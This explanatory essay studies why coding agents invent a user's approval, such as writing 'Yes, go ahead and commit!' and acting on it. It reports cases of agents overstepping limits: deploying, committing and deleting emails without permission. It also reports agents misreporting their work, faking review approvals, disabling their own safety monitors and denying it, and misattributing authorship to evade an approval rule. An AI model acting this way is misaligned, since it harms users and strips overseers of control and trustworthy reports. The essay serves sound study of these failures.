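# Do language models learn to predict and supply the approval they expect?

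## What it means for a model to predict, seek or supply approval

Coding agents are language models that read files, run commands and edit code with some independence, stopping now and then to ask the user before going on. Sometimes an agent asks "Shall I commit this?", meaning whether to save its changes to the project's permanent history, gets no reply, then writes "Yes" in the user's place and commits. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) collects reports of this kind about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the session behind one of them is public as *Claude Conversation Log* (2026).

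This can be called confabulated consent, meaning permission that a model attributes to a user who never gave it, and that the model acts or relies on. In neurology, confabulation is when patients fill gaps in memory with inventions they believe are true. The name leaves open why the model invented the permission. "Yes" may have been the most likely continuation of that kind of conversation, or training on human ratings and automated scoring may have taught models to anticipate approval and to produce it when it doesn't arrive.

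### How a chat model works

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During pretraining, developers adjust the model on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well, and the result is called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author, because continuing a story or a forum argument well requires some understanding of the people in it.

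A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. The *RLHF Book*, a textbook on the further training of base models, gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

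That further training is called post-training. In one part of it, developers show the model good answers to copy. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. A newer method replaces the predicted preference with something a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Whatever does the scoring, in training or in testing, is called the grader. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides graders into code, models and people.

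A conversation reaches the model as one sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each speaker begins. The part marked as the human's is the user turn. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, warns that a model may continue the user's message if no marker shows that the assistant's reply has begun. The harness is the software that assembles the sequence, runs the tools the model calls for and marks who said what. Anthropic points out that anyone who tests an agent is testing the harness and the model together. When an agent misbehaves, we are likewise observing the harness and the model together.

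### Predicting, seeking and supplying

People who discuss cases like the commit tend to conflate three things a model might be doing: predicting whether someone will approve, acting to gain approval, and writing the approval itself.

A reward model is the clearest example of a model that only predicts approval. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, it is a language model trained to score answers in line with the choices people made between two answers. It can predict approval quite well, but it doesn't try to win approval or write replies to users. A chat model can also predict approval without acting on the prediction, for instance when it judges that a user would probably agree to a change but waits for the user's answer.

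A model seeks approval when its expectation of someone's approval or disapproval affects what it does. Suppose training has made a model sensitive to signs that a writer is proud of a weak poem, and it praises the poem because of those signs. The model has sought the writer's approval, even though it hasn't generated the writer's thanks. ("Expects" and "believes" are shorthand here. They mean that the model carries information about what someone will approve, and that it would behave differently if that information were different.) Seeking approval requires some prediction of what will be approved, but the prediction can be wrong. For example, a model can tailor its code to a test that does not exist.

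A model can earn approval without seeking it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) counts a model as reward-seeking only to the extent that it has an internal representation of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader favours. A shorter account of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult tests to be skipped. This habit is rewarded, but the model can have it without any notion of a grader. Conversely, a model that does represent its grader may behave impeccably for as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Behaviour that earns approval is therefore weak evidence of seeking on its own, and the better test is whether the behaviour would change if the model came to expect a different verdict.

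The ability to supply approval is unremarkable in itself. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the human side of a conversation, including the uneven phrasing and half-hearted effort of real users. Developers need such models for testing. Anthropic describes customer service benchmarks in which one model plays the customer while another does the job. A simulated customer who accepts a refund has supplied approval that no model was seeking, and the same model would write a refusal if given a different persona. Everyone involved in these tests knows that the customer is made up. Consent is confabulated only when an agent treats the invented words as a real person's.

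In the commit case, the model may have predicted, sought and supplied approval, or only supplied it. A "Yes" in the user turn shows that it supplied approval. We would need other evidence to tell whether it also predicted the user's actual opinion or sought anyone's approval.

### Whose approval

"Approval" can mean permission or a favourable judgment, and the people and programs that might approve a model's work do not all give the same kind.

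Only the present user can give permission. If the user has agreed to nineteen of the last twenty requests, a model may be justified in thinking they are very likely to agree to the next one, but that is a prediction from the user's habits, and the user has not yet agreed. A model that confabulates consent is therefore at fault even when it guesses correctly that the user would agree.

The human raters whose judgments train a reward model are different people from the user. They had earlier judged which answers were better, usually for other people's prompts, and they know nothing of the current conversation. Their preferences shape the chat model only indirectly, through a reward model that the *RLHF Book* describes as at best a proxy for the real objective. Raters might prefer an assistant that asks before it acts, or one that gets on with the work, but neither preference would be consent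 from the person whose project it is.

Automated checks, rather than anyone's opinion, may decide the grade in a training task. Anthropic sketches a task in which an agent must close a security hole that lets people log in with an empty password. Among other checks, the grader runs named tests and looks for a blocked login in the security log. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what happened, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. For example, an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. If an agent invents a "Yes" to give itself permission, a grader that checks only the outcome would pass the run as long as the code worked, but one that checks the transcript could fail it. Simulated users are common in conversational tests but rarer elsewhere, so in many automated tasks an agent that stops to ask for permission presumably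 gets no reply.

These approvers can favor incompatible answers. In one test prompt from Højmark and colleagues, the user asks for a random odd number, but stray-looking metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones, so no answer can satisfy both. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish the developer, whose intentions the training was meant to serve, from both the user and the grader. In the commit case, the developer presumably wants the agent to wait for a real reply, so the agent probably didn't invent one to please the developer.

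For the same reason, evidence about one approver does not automatically carry over to another. Flattery by a chatbot, for example, is weak evidence about whether a coding agent tailors its work to a test script. A model trained heavily with RLHF may be most sensitive to what earns approval in conversation, while a model trained mainly on automatically checked code may be most sensitive to it in coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input, rather than of the model in general. The approvers can still be linked, because a model might reasonably infer that users like whatever graders reward. A change that looks like deference to the grader could then be an attempt to serve the user.

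### The rival explanations

The simplest explanation is that the model wrote a note to itself, the harness filed it under the user's name, and the model then read it as an instruction. The model's later claim that the user had said so would then accurately reflect a corrupted record. Dwyer proposed this at first. He later added that readers had doubted it, because people had seen similar behaviour in other interfaces and with other companies' models, often when a conversation was nearing the maximum length the model can handle. A labelling fault explains well why the model trusted the note, but it explains the wording less well, since "Yes, go ahead" is an odd thing to write to oneself.

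The pattern-completion explanation starts from the wording of the conversation. A question such as "Shall I commit this?" is normally answered with a yes. The project in the public log belonged to Daniel Janus, a programmer who was having Claude translate a piece of language software from Haskell into Clojure. *Translating non-trivial codebases with Claude*, his account of the project, describes much of his own part as saying "Continue" and "Yes please". After an hour of those replies, almost any predictor would predict another. This explanation doesn't require the model to have a stake in the answer; it wrote the next speaker's line because it failed to stop at the end of its own. One commenter on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a forum post about similar incidents, adds that base models do this freely and that role markers normally prevent it, so the explanation must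 cover why the markers failed. Simulator theory, the view that a language model is a predictor playing characters, is the most developed version of this explanation.

If the model is seeking the user's approval, training has made its behaviour depend on what it predicts this user will welcome. An invented "Yes" cannot itself please a user who has not seen it, and may annoy one who has, so the explanation must be that the model predicts the user will be glad of the commit, acts on that prediction, and expresses it by writing "Yes". This would be more plausible if the model invented permission mostly for actions the user seemed to want, and less plausible if it did so just as often for actions the user had shown signs of disliking.

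If the model is seeking reward from the grader, it produces the "Yes" for a different reason. The grader rewards finished work, and inventing permission removes an obstacle to finishing it. Another commenter on the same post raises this worry about reward hacking, which means scoring well by cheating the measure, for example by skipping a test. Reward hacking ordinarily conflicts with obeying the user, but the conflict disappears if the model invents a user who says that skipping the test is fine. This would be reward-seeking in the strict sense only if the model represented the grader and acted on what it expected the grader to reward.

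Reinforcement learning changes which text a model is likely to produce, and it could do this without making the model seek reward. If runs in which the agent somehow got past its own question scored better than runs in which it sat waiting for an answer, training could have made "Yes" more probable without giving the model any representation of a grader. The model would still be completing a pattern, but one that reward had changed. So even a clear demonstration that reinforcement learning makes invented consent more common would not show whether the model is seeking anything.

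These explanations can also be true together. In a single commit, a model might write "Yes" because it was the likely next line, the harness might let the line through and label it as the user's, and training for helpfulness might have made the model quick to act on any sign of agreement. Repairing the harness would stop the damage but wouldn't explain why the model wrote the line. Prediction and approval-seeking can also occur together, because a network that predicts text can play a character who is anxious to please. Marks and colleagues think that the traits of the Assistant, the character a chat model is trained to play, explain much of what the model does, but they leave open whether there is any source of agency outside that character. If there is none, the same commit could fairly be described both as the network only predicting and as the character seeking approval.

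## Recorded cases of models inventing a user's permission

The commit in Janus's project is one of the few public cases that show both the words a model invented and what it did next. Most involve Claude working in a coding tool. In some, the model wrote a message in the user's place. In others, it misremembered what the user had said. Agents have also reported reviews that never took place and treated a real instruction about one matter as permission for another. These failures may need different explanations.

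### Messages written in the user's place

The earliest well-documented case dates from late January 2026. Dwyer recounts in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (2026) that he asked Claude to run a local preview of an article he was writing and tell him the five worst typos or errors in it. Claude found five real ones. It then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." and published the draft with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the errors and republished the article.

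Dwyer had asked for a preview and a list, and nobody had mentioned deploying. The invented message excused the typos and set a new task, rather than answering a question Claude had asked. Dwyer generally ran his coding agents with a setting that lets them act without asking for confirmation, so Claude presumably published the page without any further check.

Dwyer noticed another case at about the same time. Claude had failed to finish a search for cheap flights, and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes or whether the results were enough. Claude then answered its own question as if it were the user. The reply began "That's enough, thanks!", picked out a fare of $875 from Amsterdam to Johannesburg as the best deal, and said the user would check the other routes by hand. This counts as permission only in that it allowed Claude to stop. Dwyer still wanted the search done and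 had to ask for it again.

*Claude Conversation Log* dates the commit session, which used Claude Opus 4.6, to 16 March 2026. Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and set out what it had done. Several background commands then finished or timed out. The user typed nothing, but the next message was "Yes, go ahead and commit! Great progress. The decodeFloat discovery was key." The invented message praised a finding about how Haskell stores decimal numbers, which Claude also listed among the key discoveries in its own closing summary, reproduced by Janus. The programmer guessed that Claude Code had wrongly treated the finished commands as input from him, giving the model a new turn to respond to while its question was still unanswered.

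A very similar case from the end of March, described in the comments on Edward James Young's thread *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, ended differently. Opus 4.6 had asked whether to commit some work and update a file of standing notes that Claude Code consults. A notice arrived that a background experiment had finished. A message beginning "Yes, please commit" then appeared, which also approved the update and specified a new default opponent for the experiments. Claude had read one file when the user interrupted it and said they hadn't typed that. Claude agreed that the message had looked like the user's but wasn't, and said that it would disregard it and had changed nothing.

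In one case the model insisted that the user had written the message, while in the March case Claude withdrew that claim as soon as the user objected. The objection gave Claude new information, and chat models readily give way to objections even when they were right, so the withdrawal doesn't show that Claude knew all along. Nobody asked Claude about the message before the user objected, so we don't know whether it could have recognised the message as its own at that point.

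In Young's own two examples, he and another user had left Claude Code running unattended in a loop to check on the training of other models. Between checks, Claude would send itself a message beginning with "Human:" and then act on it. Some of these messages told Claude to change how it was doing the monitoring, which it did. One example is from Opus 4.6 and the other from its successor, Opus 4.7, so the behaviour wasn't confined to a single release. Young describes the messages as unprompted. If so, they differ from the two commit messages, which supplied the missing answer to a question.

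It can be hard to tell who wrote a message in an agent's transcript. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a bug report on the forum of Cursor, another company's code editor with a built-in agent, describes a session with Opus 4.7 on 27 May 2026. After the agent offered the user options A, B and C, a message appeared in Chinese, "我选B" ("I choose B"), with the date, the time and the labels that Cursor wraps around real messages. The user had not sent it, but the agent carried on as though they had. Other messages the user hadn't sent included one that read only "[Stop]" and several telling the agent that its last response had been interrupted and it should continue.

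Cursor's staff replied that two known faults were responsible. The editor itself was adding the "interrupted" message, even after complete replies, so the model had not invented it. The model was producing the fake user messages by repeating the structure of its prompt in its output, and the software didn't stop the repeated labels from passing for real ones. Staff later reported that the first fault had become much rarer in newer versions, but they were still tracking the second. The user had complained about a run of expensive requests, for which Cursor paid about $30, not about an unwanted edit.

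This is the only one of these cases in which the software's maintainers have publicly sorted the messages by origin, and they found that the model hadn't written some of them. The other reports rely on screenshots and transcripts, where a line inserted by the harness can look just like one the model wrote. We can be fairly confident that the model wrote the commit message and the one about flights, because their wording is too specific to the conversation to have come from a fixed template. A bare "[Stop]" could have come from either the model or the harness.

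There is also a weaker report about Opus 4.8. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a page advertising a paid handbook on such failures, cites a complaint that the model invented command output "and even a user instruction". This reportedly happened after Claude Code cancelled part of a batch of commands and some results came back empty. It would fit the pattern of the two commit cases, in which something other than the user's reply arrived when a reply was due.

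### False memories of what the user said

Claude wrote the order to deploy and then told Dwyer that he had given it. Telling him so was a second mistake, unless the harness had already labelled the order as his. The same doubt applies to a Reddit post that Dwyer reproduces in his April article, in which Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive processor for AI work) and then maintained that the user had given the instruction.

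A false memory can also occur without an invented message. The best example comes from a study in which researchers had a language model read 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from their own work. In one session, the user had started a planning routine. The agent was supposed to interview them about the design of a product and write their answers to a file, which other agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, and sixteen times it returned an acknowledgement that the user had answered, with no answer included.

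The agent did not mention the problem. After each empty result, it wrote in its reasoning that the user had made a particular choice, such as selecting "Auto-merge when possible". It wrote a file of implementation decisions, committed it, and gave the user a summary of what they had supposedly decided. The user replied that they were confused about why nobody had asked them any questions and where the answers had come from. The agent then wrote that it had been "effectively making up all the decisions myself". The commit was undone after the user objected.

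This case is more informative than the disputed messages because we know what input the model had, and it included no misfiled note that the model could have misread. The harness had reported that an answer existed, which gave the model some reason to believe that the user had chosen, but it had no basis for any of the sixteen choices. The inventions were selections among options, with no flattery and no prohibition removed, but they still had the effect of permission because they allowed the agent to go ahead with a design that the user had never seen.

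### False reports of review

Software teams often require a second person, or a separate reviewing program, to approve a change before anyone merges it into the shared version of the project. In the same 8,600 sessions, the researchers also found agents that invented this approval. Some said a review had passed before it had finished, some claimed approval from reviewing agents that had not given it, and some fabricated a human's approval.

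The study reports rates per session, but its two main figures combine false approvals with other misconduct in unknown proportions. The researchers found severe "monitor evasion" in 1.9% of sessions. This category covers any unauthorised weakening of a check on the agent's work, including deleting a failing test or switching off the automatic checks that run before a commit. They found severe "overselling", which covers misleading claims about the work, such as reporting that all tests pass when no test has run, in 1.8%. A case counted as severe if its consequences were serious or the misconduct was flagrant, and inventing an approval record was one thing that could make it flagrant.

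The method was fairly careful. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a long written rubric, a model from another company then argued for an innocent explanation of every case judged severe, and the researchers checked samples by hand. But one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's instructions set explicit review rules. Many of the other sessions required no review, so they had none to evade. The overall rate of 1.9% therefore depends a good deal on how one person works, and the rate is probably higher among sessions that have such rules.

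Anthropic describes a related case in the system card (a developer's published report on testing a new model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with extra safeguards on Fable. A user at the company asked Claude to help merge a change. Company rules required two approvals because an agent had written the code. Claude's memory files, the notes it carries between sessions, included a rule to always list the human as the author. Listing the human as the author cut the requirement to one approval, and Claude worked out that the user could then approve the change himself. Claude prepared a version of the change under the user's name, but a permission check blocked the attempt to upload it, and Claude left that step to the user.

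Claude lied about who had written the code so that it would need one fewer approval. It did not claim that anybody had approved the code, and the remaining approval would have been genuine, so this is a borderline case of confabulated consent. The memory file brings it closer, because Anthropic reports that Claude had itself saved the instruction there earlier. A workaround from one session had become standing guidance for later ones, and to an agent that reads it, such a note looks like authorisation even if no user ever gave it.

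Anthropic took the example from a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model. It is one of nine, about 1% of the sample, in which Claude worked around a block instead of stopping. The count includes workarounds of every sort, and Anthropic used Claude to find them, so it gives only a rough indication of how often agents bypass obstacles they should have respected.

### Permission read into a real instruction

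An agent can also treat a real instruction as permission, without inventing anything the user said. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents, while doing internal coding work, had weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether they should preserve the monitoring, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One had an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched a chat history, and treated this as a reason to silence automatic alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor so that a program would match the version it was copying from, then falsely told the user it hadn't.

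The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring switched off. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much determination to finish the job, but it had no explanation it found satisfactory.

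The instructions in these incidents were real, but the agents stretched what they covered. It is hard to say when stretching an instruction becomes a false claim of consent, because people do it all the time and users often want it. The researchers who read the 8,600 sessions used a standard that seems sensible. A short "yes" counts as authorisation if the agent has just explained which check it wants to bypass, but "just get it done" does not, because the user may not know that a check is involved. By that standard, a request to stay quiet during a search does not authorise an agent to silence a security alert.

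The second agent's denial is harder to interpret. If the agent had sincerely believed it was allowed to remove the monitor, it would have had little reason to hide the removal. But agents misreport their own work quite often, and we can't tell from its false denial how it had understood the instruction earlier.

### Overstepping without inventing consent

A much larger figure has also circulated, that agents exceed their authority in 19.2% of runs. It comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark AuthorizationBench. They turned 44 real cases of agents going beyond their instructions into 286 tasks. For each task, they wrote down what the user had asked for, what would count as finishing, and which specific actions lay outside the request. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three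 harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs.

A run counted against the agent if the agent took at least one of the listed actions. In one task, the user lets the agent consult a programming forum about an error, and the agent posts a reply there through the user's account. The score did not depend on whether the agent believed it had permission or said that it did. Between 10.5% and 26.6% of runs counted against the agent, depending on the configuration. More reasoning barely changed the average rate. Ordinary pressures in the task led to overstepping more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in it (17.6%).

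Overstepping is thus a much broader category than inventing consent, and an agent can overstep while admitting that it had no permission. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts an example from February 2026, when Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop. When she asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and that it had violated it, and it did not claim that she had given permission.

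AuthorizationBench was also poorly suited to detecting invented replies, because Zhang and colleagues supplied a simulated user who responds whenever the agent makes contact, agreeing to proposals within the request and refusing those outside it. The benchmark therefore did not recreate the situation in which Claude answered its own question about the commit. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted this user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the runs in which they did not. The refusals may have worked, or agents may have asked in runs where they were already more cautious. Either way, the result is evidence about agents that receive a real answer. The 19.2% is also a rate on tasks modelled on known failures, so it does not estimate how often agents go too far in everyday jobs.

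### What the invented messages say, and which ones people notice

Only the two messages about commits are simple cases of a model saying yes to itself, and one of those also adds a new instruction. The message about typos orders a deployment that nobody had proposed. The H100 message extends a job to another machine, and the messages in Young's monitoring loops change the job itself. The Cursor message chooses an option. The flight message calls off the work, as does "[Stop]", if the model wrote it.

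The longer invented messages are all good-tempered. They include "please", "thank you" and praise for the progress so far, and none of those quoted in the reports criticises the model's work. This suggests that models may learn to supply the approval they expect, but there are only a handful of messages, and most come from sessions that were going well. Training that taught models to supply missing approval would easily explain the two commits, but would not by itself explain a choice of B or an invented "stop". Pattern completion can explain the whole set, but it could explain almost any other set equally well, so the fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

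The recorded cases are also a skewed sample. Dwyer saw the behaviour several times in one day and then not again for months, and he wondered whether it happens every so often and people only notice when the model "gives itself permission to do something bad". A user who finds an unfinished draft on their website will search the conversation to learn how it got there. They have no reason to search if the invented message told the agent to wait, or asked for something they were about to request anyway.

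The invented approval in the commit session may have nearly gone unnoticed. After an hour of approvals, Janus probably wanted the commit. The exchange took place in March, but he shared it publicly in April, after Dwyer's article had drawn attention to the problem. Other users may have dozens of invented approvals in their histories and no reason to read them. People who leave confirmation prompts on are even less likely to notice, because the tool normally asks the real person for confirmation before running a risky command, so an invented "yes" does no visible damage.

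Public reports may make invented permission look more typical of invented messages than it is. Suppose a model invented refusals, questions and approvals in equal numbers. The approvals would lead to actions, some of which would annoy people enough to report them, so the public record would consist largely of approvals. A high share of permissions in the reports would therefore be weak evidence that models lean towards approval. The high share of reports about Claude is also weak evidence that Claude invents messages more often than other models, because Claude Code is popular among programmers, who read logs and post them.

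Collections by experts are also selective. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, lists 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions (a separate collection from the 44 behind AuthorizationBench). Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where its staff picked the most interesting of more than a hundred instances of cheating. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, which reflects which company publishes such incidents more than whose agents misbehave. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. The catalogue is evidence that such incidents happen, but it cannot be used to estimate how often.

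The researchers avoided much of this problem by reading all 8,600 sessions in full, because the judge examined each one whether or not the user complained. But even a full session can leave the user's wishes unclear. In one, the agent repeatedly merged changes and overrode the project's protections, and the user simply asked for more commits. It is impossible to tell from the transcript alone whether the user was glad to skip the usual process or never realised that the agent was skipping it.

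## How a chat model comes to write the user's side of a conversation

In a session like Janus's, the model continues a single sequence of tokens, which appears on screen as two parties taking turns. One token usually determines whether the model stops at the end of its own reply or goes on to write the user's next message.

### One exchange as the model receives it

A chat template is the set of rules by which software turns a conversation into that run of tokens. Developers of open models publish theirs, and a commenter on *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* posted a short transcript in the template of Qwen 3, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The transcript opens with a start marker, the word "system", the instruction "You are a cat" and an end marker. The user's message, "hello", and the assistant's reply follow the same format, each labeled with its role.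 In the reply, the cat meows, remarks on the sunshine and asks whether the user brought a treat. After the reply's end marker, the user asks in a new message for an explanation of language models suitable for a five-year-old.

Each start or end marker is a special token, a single entry in the model's vocabulary with no other use. "System", "user" and "assistant" are ordinary words that follow a start marker.

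When the user types "hello", the harness gives the model all the text up to the start of the assistant's turn. The model writes the reply one token at a time and then writes an end marker, called the stop token, because an end marker followed every finished reply in its training data. The server running the model stops generating when this token appears. The harness then shows the reply and waits for the user. The model isn't running between turns, and it starts again only when the harness sends back the whole conversation with something new at the end.

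Agents stop for more than one reason. The cloud company Modal explains that in Harmony, the format of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, one marker ends a finished answer and another ends a request to use a tool. The serving software has to recognize every such marker, and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, has a function in its *harmony utils* that looks them up. After a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and restarts the model without human involvement. Over a long job, it may do this dozens of times for each message a person types.

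### Why a chat model can write the user's part

A chat model can write a user's messages, even though it was trained to be an assistant, because of which tokens its training covers.

When developers train a model to copy good answers, they give it whole conversations, including the users' messages. At each position the training software looks at the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and adds a penalty that grows as the probability shrinks. The total penalty is the loss, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. With loss masking, the software leaves some positions out of the total:

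L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model assigned to it given all the tokens before it, and the mask mₜ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's replies and 0 for the rest. The user's messages affect the model's predictions of the reply, but training doesn't penalize the model for predicting those messages badly.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, call this masking standard and suggest that it lets the model's internal activity on the user's text go entirely towards understanding it, because the model doesn't have to predict the user's next word. Developers still have to choose masking, and they can get it wrong. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a popular library for this kind of training, developers have to switch masking on, and it works only if the template marks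 where the assistant's text begins and ends. Most templates that come with models lack those marks, so Hugging Face supplies corrected versions for common model families. A contributor to the forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* warns that a training run can finish without errors while the mask covers the wrong tokens. The contributor prefers to store each prompt and answer separately and train only on the answer. In their example, the answer ends with the end marker and nothing comes after it.

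A model trained this way learns to stop at the end of its turn, but it learns nothing new about what a user would say next, and it doesn't learn to avoid saying it. During pretraining the model had to predict every speaker in the plays, interviews and forum threads it read, and masked training has no penalty aimed at removing that ability. Later training changes the same network, so the ability may drift, but there is good evidence that it survives.

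*Magpie* (2024) produces training data cheaply by having a chat model write the user's turns. Its template gives Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct a question, the answer to it and the marker that opens the user's next turn. The template ends there, so the model writes the most natural continuation, which is whatever a user would ask next. The only other guidance is a system message explaining that the user will ask follow-up questions.

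A commenter on Young's thread suspected that Anthropic must have trained Claude to predict users, perhaps through carelessness with its data. That may be so, but *Magpie* shows that an ordinary chat model will write a user's message without such training if it is in a position where one comes next. The hard part is explaining how Claude got into that position when no one had put it there.

### Where the boundary fails

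The model predicts the end marker as it does any other token, so it can fail to produce it. A model that gave the marker a probability of 99.9% at the end of every reply would still continue past the end about once in a thousand replies, and heavy users of coding agents receive a thousand replies quickly. The model could then write another paragraph of its own or the next speaker's line.

The software can also mishandle the marker after the model writes it. A bug report on NVIDIA's developer forum describes a hosted copy of gpt-oss-120b whose replies included, as visible text, the marker that is supposed to end an answer. The report doesn't mention an invented user. But if a server missed the marker and kept generating, the model could open a user turn with genuine special tokens, and nothing in the text would distinguish that turn from a real one.

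In Young's monitoring loops, Claude wrote the label "Human:" in ordinary characters. A server that checks only for the end marker does not stop at this label, so the invented message stays inside the assistant's turn and only its wording suggests a different speaker. Cursor's fake messages got through in much the same way. According to staff replies in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, the editor had not escaped the labels it wraps around real messages, meaning it had not altered their characters so that they would be treated only as text.

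A model can lose track of the boundary between the user's turn and its own even with no coding tool present. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026), a post on the blog Austin's Nerdy Things, describes nearly 1,400 requests to Claude Opus 5, some sent through Amazon's cloud service and some directly to Anthropic's, most with no system message. Claude ran the requests and drafted the analysis for the blogger, and an OpenAI model checked the statistics. Many of the requests were just three dashes, which mark a break in a document in a common text format. On Anthropic's service, Claude answered the dashes with a whole document in seven to ten of every twelve tries, when a sensible reply would have been to ask what the user meant.

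In another request, the blogger sent the opening lines of a web page's settings, which broke off at the word "post". One reply began with "_id", turning the user's last word into "post_id". Claude had continued the user's text instead of answering it. The blogger had first suspected that pieces of the chat template were leaking into the replies, but a fixed template could not produce an ending that fit whatever the user had just typed.

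In two of the runs, Claude also invented a user. In one, it wrote a message from someone learning to make mooncakes for an 84-year-old grandmother and stopped mid-sentence. It then wrote a marker that opens its private reasoning, worked out what the user had probably been about to ask, and gave advice on the dough. Such stray markers appeared in only about 1% of the replies.

A single line of instructions almost eliminated the problem when it indicated that a conversation was going on. With a system message explaining that Claude was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, none of 24 tries produced a document. With "You are a helpful assistant", 9 of 12 still did. Coding tools supply a great deal of evidence that a conversation is going on, so the problem is presumably far less common in ordinary use of Claude Code than in these tests.

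### Notices in the user's place

In Claude Code, a "user" label is weak evidence that a person wrote the text. In sg4tech's *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026), a developer examined 88 Claude Code threads and found that 86.7% of the 17,305 entries marked "user" were not plausibly typed by a person. These entries were tool results, reminders and instructions that the software had inserted. The logs come from one developer and may differ from the text that reaches the model.

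In the commit session, notices of this kind apparently restarted Claude after it had asked its question and stopped properly. It could have commented on the finished commands or said it was still waiting, but an answer normally follows an open question.

A notice that a background task has finished can displace a user's real approval as well as prompt the model to invent one. In February, timvisher-dd (2026) described a fault in software that connects outside programs to Claude's coding agent. When a background task finished, the model took an extra turn, which the software left waiting in a queue. When the user then typed "yes", they got the model's response to the finished task.

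Anthropic has since added a line to each notice saying that nobody has typed anything, so that Claude won't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals", according to a release note for Claude Code. This is the company's clearest public acknowledgement of the problem, although Anthropic promises only that Claude won't act on such approvals, not that it won't write them. According to another release note, Anthropic also fixed a more straightforward error, in which Claude Code treated messages from scheduled tasks and other online services as keyboard input. Anthropic reclassified these messages as notices, so they can no longer approve a pending action in auto mode, where software decides which actions may go ahead without asking the user.

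The user's turn can still contain text that the user didn't write. When an add-on attaches text to a user's message, Claude Code previously sent that text as a system message, but since a change Anthropic made in November 2026, the text stays in the user's turn.

### How models judge who is speaking

These faults explain how an invented message gets into the conversation, but not why the model then accepts it as the user's. One possible reason is that the harness labeled the message wrongly. Another, proposed by Ye and colleagues, is that models judge who wrote a text largely by how it sounds.

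Researchers took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped identical copies in the markers for five roles: system, user, private reasoning, assistant's reply and tool output. They recorded a model's internal activity as it processed the copies, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the markers around a passage from that activity. Because the words were the same in every copy, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The probe gives each token a probability of belonging to each role.

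They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening, which gpt-oss-20b read in three versions. The passages of private reasoning scored an average of 85% as reasoning with the correct markers and 83% with no markers. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, the same passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The style of the passages had the same internal effect as the markers, and when the two conflicted, the scores followed the style.

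The researchers repeated the comparison with user messages from 200 real conversations and four open models. When they relabelled the messages as tool output, the models' activity still marked them as user text with a probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model. The probability of tool output never exceeded 20%.

These scores also predicted behaviour. In a thousand trials in which a web page contained an instruction the user had not given, agents obeyed it 2% of the time when it scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest. The scores alone wouldn't show that the confusion matters, because a probe can pick up a pattern that the model doesn't use.

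All four models are open, with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Claude is not among them. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) has since built similar probes for newer Qwen and Gemma models, but describes its work with user messages as exploratory. The main comparison also moved user text into tool output, while an invented "Yes" appears in the assistant's own turn or in a turn that the model has opened by mistake. Still, the same weakness probably extends to those cases. "Yes, go ahead and commit!" sounds like a user, and a model that identifies speakers by how the text sounds would tend to attribute it to the user, whatever label the harness had given it.

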